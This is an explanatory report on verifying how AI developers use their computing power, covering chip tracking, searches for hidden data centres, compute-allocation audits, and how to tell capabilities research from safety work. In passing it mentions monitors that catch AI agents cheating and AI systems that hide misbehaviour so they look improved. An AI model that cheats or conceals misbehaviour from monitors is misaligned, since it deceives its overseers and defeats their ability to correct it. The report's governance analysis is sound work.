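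Nvidia already offers a partial version. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which mainly monitors the health of large groups of GPUs, became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to install it. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that a small program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips and sends them to a service that Nvidia runs. US officials can use the results in audits. The chips contain no built-in GPS or remote off-switch. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system uses signal delay.

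The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Because the software runs on the customer's own machines, it is probably better at catching careless customers than determined ones.

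Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips* reported that the original version gave companies six months after enactment to put location checks on export-controlled chips. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which still has to pass. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The bill targets smuggling to China, so it would not count the chips that American developers run at home.

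### Searching for undeclared sites

Satellite imaging requires nobody's permission, so it is the natural way to find sites that an operator has not declared. A large data centre is recognisable by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this sign becomes less useful as the site gets smaller. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed.

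| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, odd on a building of about 2,000 m² | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

The evidence for a detection limit near 10 megawatts comes from a single project, an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier found every data centre above that size in its test and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Infrared images can add heat signatures, and electricity records can also help, though they too are less useful for small sites. Aircraft get a closer view but need access to the airspace. Sensors that detect vibration from fans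 and compressors have to be near the building, so they can help confirm a suspected site but aren't practical for searching a whole country.

These results assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

A stricter limit on training compute is much harder to enforce because breaking it takes fewer chips. Four of the proposed international agreements set a strict ceiling on a training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Exceeding the highest ceiling within a year would take about 79,000 H100-equivalents, a cluster that would be hard to conceal. The lowest could be exceeded in the same time with about 79, which would fit in a shipping container.

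Better algorithms would also let a violator use a smaller site. If algorithms become 3.5 times more efficient each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 8,000 in two years, fewer than satellites can reliably find. A violator could also divide the chips among several buildings. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, and one project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Nobody knows whether this approach can keep up with the largest centralised runs. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should rely mainly on tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres.

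Employees may know about a site that satellites miss. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. These don't require access to the building, but they do require people willing to talk and a safe way to do so. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected from illegal chip exports. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill, which still needed the House's approval, would not reward someone who reported a hidden but lawfully purchased cluster. Small sites also employ few people, so whistleblower programmes and interviews become less effective at about the same site size as satellite imagery does.

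### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines accounts of declared material with inspections, cameras and satellite images, because each covers some of the others' gaps. An inspectorate for chips could do the same. Its job would be easier in one respect, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas much nuclear material passes through plants as powder or liquid, which operators can't measure exactly.

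In other respects, tracking chips is harder than tracking nuclear material. Handling uranium or plutonium leaves traces that inspectors can find by taking environmental samples, but a removed chip leaves nothing comparable behind. The number of chips that matters also keeps falling as algorithms improve, while physics sets a fairly stable minimum for the material in a bomb. And someone on another continent can use a chip while it stays in its rack, so an inspector who finds every chip in place may still have missed a violation.

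Some proposals would allow chips to be disabled remotely. This goes further than the nuclear model, in which the IAEA works with the consent of its member states and cannot switch off a reactor remotely. Ansari expects many governments to reject chips that a foreign power could disable.

### Chips that a company uses but does not hold

For a single developer, the balance becomes:

compute available = chips owned − chips rented out + chips rented + chips that affiliates and contractors run on its behalf

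Cloud providers can supply much of the third term. Their billing systems record which chips each customer uses and for how many hours, and Ansari considers such records usable today. But each provider sees only the use of its own chips. BLOOM, a language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory have looked like 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. The auditor therefore has to add up records from many providers and know which customers belong together.

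The United States has just written rules for a similar problem. For years its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could rent them in other countries. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian company, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre for the Chinese group Alibaba. Malaysian agencies are still checking Speedmatrix. Its parent, Megaspeed, says it takes its obligations under US export law "extremely seriously".

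Since November 19, 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre it knows will give large amounts of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. At 40 percent of top speed, that many chips would do close to 10²⁵ operations in a year.

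Several of the tests in the rule would suit an audit of a developer:

- It goes by the location of the ultimate parent company, so a foreign subsidiary doesn't escape.
- It covers access through intermediaries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that it also reaches firms that train or provide models for a restricted company.
- It applies when a data centre starts serving a restricted customer with chips that it installed earlier, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
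- If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead.

The rule may also miss capacity spread across unconnected sites. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, those that share resources and work as a unified whole. A company might therefore rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, stay below the limit at every site, and have 7,000 chips for experiments that don't need to run together. An audit of a developer would have to total all the computing capacity it uses, linked or not.

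The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, was still pending in early December, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

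Research done with other developers' models is harder to count. A company under a research cap could have a rival's coding agents write its experiments. The work would run on the rival's chips, and the rival would report it as customer service, a use that most pacing rules encourage. Two developers that bought each other's models for research could both appear cautious. To prevent this, each would have to list its sales to other AI developers separately, and the auditor would have to convert the purchases into chip time and add them to the buyer's research total. Invoices would show the purchases, but to convert them the auditor would also need the seller to reveal how much compute its models use per answer, which companies have commercial reasons to keep secret.

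## How a company would record and disclose its use of compute

An auditor who has counted all of a developer's chips still has to find out what they were used for. Verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), which Lifland proposed in November 2026, would provide that information. In the process Larsen and Dean set out, a company logs every job on its chips, sorts the jobs by purpose, publishes the totals and has an auditor check them. Lifland would like the reports to be public but thinks publishing them is less necessary than auditing them.

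He argues, with medium confidence, that almost any rule for pacing AI needs this kind of audit unless the rule is as drastic as switching the chips off. If a rule makes a company wait before it uses a new model in its own research, the auditor has to establish that no internal job runs the model. That requires telling internal jobs from customers' jobs and knowing about every chip. Safety requirements raise the same problem. A company required to monitor its AI agents could do so on the chips that the auditor sees and turn the monitoring off elsewhere.

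### Logging every job

The log is a database with one entry for each workload, such as a training run, an experiment or a batch of customer requests. Every entry records the chip type, the time window and the GPU-hours. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

| Workload | Who ran it | What it used | Links to other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents it started, and the agent that started it |
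| Service to customers | API key or login | Model, tokens, transcript if kept | Whether the data feeds training |
| Inference for the company's own use | API key | Model, tokens, transcript if kept | Research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens, transcript if kept | The workloads it monitors |

A token is a word or part of a word, and an API key is a code that identifies whoever sends requests to a model.

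The links matter because AI agents now start some jobs. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to The Indian Express's *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. An engineer might ask one agent a question, and the agent might launch a hundred experiments to answer it. Without links, the auditor would see a small inference job and a hundred experiments but couldn't trace them to the engineer's request.

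Larsen and Dean include a made-up extract from such a log. One entry records an employee's training job that used 96,000 GPU-hours, equal to 4,000 chips running for a day, and lists the training script and a dataset of web text. Another records a customer's requests, which total 41 million tokens. The entry for a misuse classifier also shows 41 million tokens, as expected if it processed the same requests. A classifier that processed far more text than customers had sent would probably be doing other work as well.

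Some entries will have no transcript. Under a "zero data retention" agreement, the provider keeps no copy of what the customer sends or receives, so the log can show how many tokens the model processed but not their content. Such agreements protect hospitals, law firms and other customers with confidential data. A provider could also use one to hide its own research, by running the work through a cooperative customer's account and keeping no transcripts for anyone to read later.

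### Converting different chips into one unit

The company then adds up GPU-hours from chips that differ greatly in speed. To get a total in H100-equivalents, it multiplies each chip's hours by a conversion ratio, and the choice of ratio can change the reported allocation. Anthropic faces this problem because it uses Nvidia and AMD chips as well as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's share prospectus gives no percentage for any of them.

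A made-up company with two types of chip shows how. It uses 10,000 newer chips for capabilities R&D and 90,000 H100s for everything else, and all of them run for the same number of hours. If one newer chip counts as r H100s, the research share is

10,000r / (10,000r + 90,000).

| H100s per newer chip (r) | Research, in H100-equivalents | Everything else | Reported research share |
|---|---|---|---|
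| 1 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10.0% |
| 1.5 | 15,000 | 90,000 | 14.3% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 90,000 | 18.2% |
| 3 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 25.0% |

The company does the same work in every row, but it would comply with a 15 percent cap at a ratio of 1.5 and exceed it at a ratio of 2.

Engineers could honestly disagree about the ratio. A newer chip might do three times as many operations per second as an H100 but fetch data from memory only one and a half times as fast. A ratio of 3 would then fit training a large model, which depends heavily on the speed of operations, while a ratio of 1.5 would fit producing text for customers, which often depends more on memory speed.

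A high ratio can also favour the company. If it did its research on 20,000 H100s and its other work on 40,000 newer chips, a ratio of 2 would give a research share of 20 percent and a ratio of 3 would give 14.3 percent. If the company could choose the ratio after assigning the work, it could pick whichever helped it. Larsen and Dean would require the company to publish its ratios, so that outsiders could recalculate the share with others. Fixing the ratios before each reporting period would also stop the company from adjusting them to fit the result.

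### Estimating idle capacity

Larsen and Dean count downtime as idle compute, along with spare chips and new racks that have not yet started work. An idle chip runs no workload and so produces no ordinary log entry, which means that the company has to estimate this part of the total:

available GPU-hours = logged GPU-hours + idle GPU-hours

A company with one million H100-equivalents would have to account for 336 million GPU-hours in a two-week report. If its log contained 312.5 million, the remaining 23.5 million, or 7 percent, would be idle.

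The simplest way to estimate idle time is to subtract the logged hours from the total, but this would also count any unlogged job as idle time. At 40 percent of an H100's top speed, 23.5 million GPU-hours amount to about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the EU AI Act's threshold for a single model. An auditor would therefore want separate evidence that the chips were idle, such as repair records, installation dates and electricity readings.

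### A worked disclosure

Larsen and Dean's two made-up allocations, introduced earlier, show what the finished report would contain. The version below separates customer traffic that feeds training from the rest of capabilities R&D:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Service to customers whose data feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
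| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Capabilities total (first two rows)** | **66%** | **20%** |

The capabilities total is 66 percent rather than 64 because it includes compute that both served customers and produced training data. When a company trains on a model's earlier exchange with a customer, Larsen and Dean count all the GPU-hours used for that exchange as capabilities work. They do the same if the company paraphrases the exchange first, so a company could not lower its total by rewording the data.

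The paced company moves 46 percentage points of its compute out of capabilities. Of these, 32 go to serving customers, 7 to the classifiers and 7 to the other research. Each of the three grows to about 2.7 times its former share. Since the fleet stays the same size, the example assumes that customers would want 2.7 times as much service. Anthropic reports more demand than it can meet, but demand may not be that high at current prices.

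The paced figures also assume that the company trains on a much smaller share of its customers' traffic. The share falls from about a tenth without pacing (2 of the 21 points that serve customers) to about 1 point in 52 with pacing. If the company kept training on a tenth of the traffic, that traffic would take 5 points, and the capabilities total would be 24 percent instead of 20. A company could comply with a cap on its research teams and still exceed the total because its product had become more popular.

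Anthropic spent about 66 percent of its compute budget, measured in dollars, on research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That share includes safety research and the company's everyday use of its own models, which Larsen and Dean would count separately from capabilities R&D.

Outsiders could use a company's disclosed research compute to estimate how fast it is moving. In November 2026, METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company has good reason to give its researchers more compute for experiments when they become more productive. After accounting for this, he puts AI's share below half. He has to infer how much R&D compute grew, but a series of audited disclosures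 would show it.

In the model that Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55 multiplied by R&D compute raised to the power 0.45. If the example company cut research from 66 to 20 percent of its compute and kept the same fleet and labour, its pace would fall to (20/66)^0.45, or about 58 percent of what it was. The actual fall would probably be larger, because AI agents do part of the labour and their compute would come out of the same 20 percent.

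### What the company publishes

Larsen and Dean suggest a report every two weeks. Besides the allocation, it would contain:

- the conversion ratios for each type of chip
- the method behind the estimate and the audit
- possible mistakes, discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate
- descriptions of about 30 projects that the company classified as having little effect on capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to their compute

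Larsen and Dean want the company to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. It could begin with the safety framework that large developers publish under the California law SB 53, and later move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation with stronger penalties. They expect that a chief executive and board who had to stand behind the figures would order thorough checks of their own. Executives could still lie, and employees could hide work from them.

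The figures could also become misleading without anyone deliberately lying. Once a company has a target for its research share, a manager has a reason to ask whether an experiment might count as safety work, and a team has a reason to buy data from outside instead of generating it. Each decision may look reasonable, but all of them lower the reported share. Larsen and Dean therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company has not misclassified capabilities work or shifted it to outside compute, which someone would have to check before signing.

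### What the auditor samples and reconciles

Lifland's auditor has to check the declared compute and rule out undeclared compute. The second task depends mostly on the chip count, but the log helps with both because the auditor can compare its entries with records kept for other reasons. Logged and idle hours should add up to the number of chips multiplied by the length of the period. Hours on rented chips should match the cloud provider's bills, and tokens logged for paying customers should match their invoices.

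Agreement between the books shows that the totals are right, but it can't expose mislabeled research jobs, because a false label doesn't change the number of hours a job uses. To find false labels, the auditor has to inspect individual jobs. Sampling jobs in proportion to the compute they used is more useful than giving every job an equal chance of selection, since a single large training run may use more compute than thousands of small experiments.

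If a tenth of the compute in a category is misclassified, a sample of 30 draws has a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least some of it. The chance is 79 percent if a twentieth is misclassified and 45 percent if a fiftieth is. In the paced example, research with little effect on capabilities takes 11 percent of all compute, so a tenth of that research is about one percent of the company's total. Each later report would add more draws.

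These odds assume that the auditor can recognise a misclassified project in the sample. A short description written by the company would be weak evidence, so the auditor would need the code, the data and probably an interview with the project's owner. A company that wanted to cheat would also avoid the category that the auditor samples most closely. Serving customers takes 51 percent of compute in the paced example, so a project hidden in a fiftieth of that would again use about one percent of the total. The auditor would therefore have to sample customer traffic too, and some of the transcripts don't exist.

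### Loopholes and the 6 percent estimate

Larsen and Dean do not think this basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company under a cap would have much more reason to mislead the auditor than one that publishes figures voluntarily. They list seven kinds of attack. Their diagram places five between the chips and the database, where a company could corrupt the log itself, and two between the database and the published report.

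Those last two worry them most because they can happen without explicit deception. A company could have capabilities work done on outside compute, which its own log would never show, or it could record a job correctly but put it in the wrong category. Better logging software wouldn't prevent either. The auditor would need records from suppliers and partners to find the outside work, and a workable definition of capabilities research to check the categories.

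Larsen and Dean argue that additional measures could limit an audit's error to about 6 percent, even under significant adversarial pressure. This is their own projection, and no one has measured the error rate in a real audit. How much the error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6 percent of a reported 15 percent share, it is less than one point and hardly matters. If it is 6 percent of the company's total compute, a company reporting 15 percent could really be using 21 percent. Under Gan's rule that progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, that company would advance about 18 percent faster than the cap allows.

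Honest mistakes in a company's reports go in both directions, so they partly cancel out over a year. But a company that deliberately understates its research compute will do so every time, so its 26 reports together are no more accurate than one.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is more sceptical of summary figures in general. It concerns agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, where one side could gain a strategic advantage by cheating secretly. Its author expects that verifying only totals, such as the operations used to train a model or the split between training and inference, would not be enough. Under VCAD, the auditor can also open individual jobs. A company might allow an auditor in its own country to do this, but a government would be very unlikely to allow a rival to.

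### Earlier promises and a first disclosure

Gan recounts that in 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to superintelligence alignment "over four years". Superintelligence alignment is research on getting AI that is far more capable than humans to act as people intend. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping the promise, because they knew neither how much compute it had secured nor how much its alignment researchers were using.

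The wording also promised less than it seemed to. The 20 percent applied to compute OpenAI had secured by the date of the pledge, and its fleet then grew very quickly. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the company had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of those would be just over 1 percent of the 1.74 million it had two years later. The true figure would be higher if "secured" included chips ordered but not yet received, and lower if "over four years" meant the researchers could receive their allotment gradually. Regular disclosure would have required OpenAI to state a total, define alignment work and set a reporting period, any of which would have exposed the ambiguity at the start.

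Researchers have also proposed collecting allocation figures for reasons other than pacing. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose more than a dozen metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. One is the distribution of compute usage, which they consider relatively straightforward for companies to track. Because no single metric is reliable, they would read it together with others, such as the number of human researchers and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff.

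Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the compute figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry, and that independent researchers make their own estimates from public sources. Confidentiality would make it easier for companies to take part, since rivals could learn a lot about their plans from a published fortnightly breakdown. But it would also prevent competitors from seeing for themselves that a company is holding back, which is one of the main benefits Larsen and Dean hope for. An industry total would be even less useful for this, because it could stay the same while one company sped up and another slowed down.

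The closest thing to a pilot came on September 17, 2026, two months before the VCAD proposals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented three measures for the public to follow: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. For the third, Anthropic examined how it used all its compute from July 13 to 20, as Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* reported. About 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development went to safety, and for research led by AI, the share was about 12 percent.

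Anthropic's counting rule is similar to, but slightly looser than, the one Larsen and Dean later proposed. Anthropic counted work as capabilities work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally, according to The Indian Express, whereas Larsen and Dean would count any work that has a positive effect on capabilities. The company calls its figures conservative. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's caveat that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort, because some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips.

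The exercise is clearly limited as a test of VCAD. Both percentages are shares of research compute, so they don't show how much of the whole fleet went to research, which is what a cap would restrict. A single week may also be unusual, especially if a large training run starts or ends around then. Anthropic also took the measurements itself, though it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, and to have them monitor measures like these. It expects the numbers to shift if companies agree to slow down together, so the July figures could serve as a baseline.

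Anthropic wants other developers to publish comparable figures but acknowledges that the industry has no standard method. Press coverage shows how easily the categories are confused. The Indian Express wrote that the 6 percent went to safety work, while Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that the 6 to 12 percent went to safety monitoring. Larsen and Dean's scheme would report safety research and misuse monitoring separately.

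## Telling capabilities research from permitted work

A company can log every job honestly and still disagree with its auditor about how much of its compute went to capabilities R&D. The logs show how many GPU-hours a job used, but whether the job made AI more capable depends on what people later do with the result, and often nobody knows that when the job runs.

The AI Futures Project gives two reasons to expect that regulators would struggle to tell capabilities research from permitted work. The company knows far more about its own work than an outsider does, and most research probably serves both safety and capabilities, so the line between them would be unclear even to someone with full information. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a job is training or inference, but this helps little because safety researchers and the engineers building the next model do both.

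### Research with two uses

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network, partly so that people can tell whether a model is deceiving them. Suppose a team that wants to know when to trust a model's explanations finds an internal pattern that appears when the model loses track of a long calculation. Engineers could use the same pattern to find problems that the model handles badly, and train the next model on more of them. The log of the original job would look the same whether or not they did this.

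Tests of dangerous abilities are just as easy to reuse. Evaluators test whether a model could automate AI research by writing research tasks and a program that scores the answers. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, needs the same two things. Larsen and Dean's made-up log includes a research job of 12,400 GPU-hours that lists an evaluation script next to a set of reinforcement-learning environments. The job could be a safety test, a training run or some of each.

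A monitoring model that detects when an AI agent is cheating protects the company, but it could also serve as a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with authors from Google DeepMind, explains why this dual use matters more than it used to. When the EU drafted its AI Act, 90 to 99 percent of training compute went to pre-training, the first stage, in which a network learns from a huge body of data. Developers now also rely heavily on reward models, AI-generated data and training in reasoning, all of which can use a lot of compute and make models more capable.

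Work on inference efficiency looks like ordinary product engineering, but coding agents and reinforcement learning also run on inference. Suppose a company keeps to a 15 percent cap and uses 10 of those points for inference. If its engineers halve the cost of an answer, those 10 points do what 20 did before, and the company can do what once took 25 points while still complying with the cap.

A customer's conversation counts as service on the day it takes place, but it may become training data months later. With a report due every two weeks, the company would often learn that a conversation belonged under capabilities only after publishing that fortnight's figure. It would then have to correct the old report or count the GPU-hours in the period when it trained on the data. If allowed to choose, it could pick whichever period had more room under the cap.

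The AI Futures Project's ban on training on customer data would avoid this problem. A ban is easier to check than a share, because any customer data in a training set would be a breach. But the ban would also stop a company from using real examples of misuse to teach its models to refuse harmful requests.

Customers can also do AI research with the model they rent. A start-up might have it design a better training method and then sell the method to the developer. Lifland wants auditors to check that such research doesn't reach the developer. They could look for payments and for transfers of code or data. But if the customer is a university that publishes the method, the developer can read the paper.

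### Counting any benefit as capabilities work

Larsen and Dean's rule counts work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, so the auditor doesn't have to weigh that effect against the gain in safety. Anthropic's looser rule does require this weighing. Chan and colleagues explain that it is difficult because an AI system that hides its misbehaviour can look like one that has improved, which makes safety harder to measure than capabilities.

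Taken literally, "any positive effect" would cover nearly all research, because even a failed experiment teaches researchers something. In practice, Larsen and Dean allow research with "minimal" benefits to capabilities, and they concede they have no precise definition. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large capabilities gains with compute that it reports using for something else.

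*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a fuller definition. It is meant to cover enough that restricting those activities would substantially slow AI progress, even if companies renamed or rearranged their work, and to be clear enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply it. The simplest definition that meets these criteria counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but under a 15 percent cap the company would then have to leave the rest of its chips idle.

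Westover and Sheffield therefore exclude some narrow safety work and product development from what they count as capabilities research. Companies could then use their remaining compute to improve safety, and customers would keep their access to the models, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. If the exclusions proved too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping one or both. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research.

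That preference takes compute away from safety research. In Larsen and Dean's paced allocation, research with little effect on capabilities takes 11 percent of compute and capabilities research takes 20 percent. If an auditor decided that half of the 11 points had some benefit for capabilities, the capabilities total would rise to 25.5 percent. To get back to 20, the company would have to cut 5.5 points from a group of projects that now included safety work, and it would probably cut that work first because the other projects bring in more money.

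A company could get around a broad definition by moving work into whatever it excludes, for example by presenting a general improvement in coding as a feature of one product. It could also exploit the treatment of small jobs. Westover and Sheffield regard activities that use very little compute as negligible, which is reasonable for calculating a share because a small job hardly changes the total. But a small experiment can lead to a method that makes every later job more efficient.

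IFP would restrict research according to how dangerous it is, so most interpretability work would presumably remain unrestricted. This assumes that officials can describe the dangerous activities before companies invent them. Someone would also still have to decide which projects count as safety work, because once a company passes a threshold, Fist and colleagues want it to move resources towards making automation safer or spreading existing AI.

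### How a spillover changes the effective share

A spillover is the benefit that safety research has for capabilities. Let c be the share of compute reported as capabilities R&D and s the share reported as safety research. Let σ be the value of safety compute for capabilities, relative to the same amount of capabilities R&D. The effective capabilities share is then

c + σs.

A company might report 5 percent for capabilities R&D and 25 percent for safety research. If a fifth of the safety research's value spills into capabilities, its effective capabilities share is 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 10 percent, twice what it reported. The AI Futures Project uses these figures in its model. The one-fifth spillover is an assumption, and the true fraction surely varies between projects. It might be near zero for a study of how people misuse a chatbot and near one for a test that the training team reuses.

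Under Gan's rule, progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so the effective share determines the speed of progress. The last column uses the formula given earlier for Gan's 18-month scenario.

| Spillover (σ) | Effective capabilities share | Pace relative to no spillover | Months to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.00 | 33.1 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 1.41 | 28.2 |
| 0.5 | 17.5% | 1.87 | 24.4 |
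| 1 | 30% | 2.45 | 21.0 |

Without a spillover, the rule delays the finish by about 15 months. A spillover of one fifth shortens the delay by five months. If σ is above 0.4, the company's effective share exceeds 15 percent, although it reported only 5 percent.

### Publishing safety research

If developers publish their research, auditors can skip most of the work of separating capabilities research from permitted work, because competitors would share any capabilities gains. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the parties would agree on some exceptions beforehand, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers who wanted to withhold more would apply to the auditors, who could read the full records and would make sure that any capabilities progress was still disclosed. A company could also meet the safety floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

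The plan relies on competitors being able to use what they read. They may not be able to if the method depends on the withheld code, or if only the largest company has enough chips to apply it. The company also learns its results first, and could use a method for months before publishing it unless the rule set a deadline.

Some safety work loses value once it is public. Attackers could study a misuse classifier's code to find ways around it, and developers could train on a published test, which would make a high score mean little. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the policy chief of Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, gives this reason for keeping a new chemistry test's questions private. The Project's system of exceptions could cover such cases, but each exception adds a project for the auditor to judge.

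Publication also spreads unintended gains. Suppose three equally large companies each follow the allocation in the worked example and can use one another's findings. If the findings don't overlap and work equally well for everyone, each company has an effective capabilities share of 5 + 3 × 5 = 20 percent. In Gan's model the companies would finish in 23.5 months instead of 28.2. Foreign competitors could read the papers too, which is one reason the Project would have American companies publish only their safety research if the United States acts alone. Its plan for an international deal instead makes all AI research public.

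### Estimating the benefit to the next model

The AI Futures Project considers another option about as good as publication. Companies would keep their safety research private, and auditors would confirm that it was really about safety. The auditors would then estimate how much a company would gain from using any capabilities insights from that research in its frontier models, and the regulator would adjust the safety floor based on that estimate.

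Auditors could base the estimate on an experiment in which they train two small models, one with the new method and one without, and compare the compute each needs to reach the same score. However, a method that helps a small model may do little for a large one, and vice versa. Forecasts could supplement the experiments. Chan and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts, although picking the better of two ideas is easier than estimating how much one idea would help.

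Safety researchers would lose less under this option than under publication, because they could use the company's best methods in their experiments. In return, the company would have to show outsiders its most valuable secrets. It could cheat by giving the auditors a weak version of a method or waiting until after the assessment to develop it fully.

### Sampling projects

Assessing every project this thoroughly would be expensive, so an auditor might assess only a sample. Larsen and Dean's scheme, which publishes about 30 descriptions drawn in proportion to compute, would take safety researchers little effort. But even a short description might alert competitors to unpublished work.

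A company can't lower its chance of selection by dividing a large project into many small ones, because the pieces together use the same compute. But each piece may look harmless by itself. A set of research tasks, a scoring model and a store of transcripts could belong to three separate safety projects and together provide most of what a training run needs. The auditor would have to follow the log's links from a sampled job to related ones. The auditor could also return to the same projects a year later to check whether the training team had used the results. That would be too late to prevent the gain, but the auditor would know which teams' labels to trust.

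### Limiting which models do the research

The model-age rule would keep recent models out of AI research of every kind, so it requires telling capabilities research from permitted work only if it has exemptions. Evaluators have to run a new model to test it, and the AI Futures Project would ideally also exempt safety research and monitoring. A company could then use its newest model for capabilities research by calling the work safety research. The Project would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse, but safety researchers would then have to work with older assistants. As a compromise, it suggests allowing AI-assisted safety research only within the published allocation.

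The rule also gives customers an advantage over the developer. The Project expects companies to release models to the public before using them in their own research, and counts this as a benefit because society gets more time to respond. During those months, an outside firm could do AI research with a better model than the developer is allowed to use internally. The developer would have a strong reason to buy the results, so the auditor would need to examine customers' research more closely than under a compute cap.

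### Whether people and AI classifiers agree

All these approaches, except allowing no exemptions, require someone to label research, and a large company runs too many jobs for people to read them all. Larsen and Dean propose a mix of AI and human classification. The AI Futures Project points out that AI auditors have an advantage with confidential material because the operator can shut them down and wipe their memories afterwards.

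It is hard to find evidence that people or AI systems would label research consistently. Westover and Sheffield require expert agreement for their definition, but that requirement isn't evidence that experts would agree.

The nearest evidence comes from chemistry. Scale AI's DualChem test has 600 questions about work that could serve good or bad purposes, such as how to synthesise a protein. FedScoop reports that about 30 leading models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best about 67 percent. The models' ratings of the severity of dual-use risk also differed significantly from the experts' ratings. Sorting AI research is a different task, and a classifier built for it might do better, but these results are a reason to test one before relying on it.

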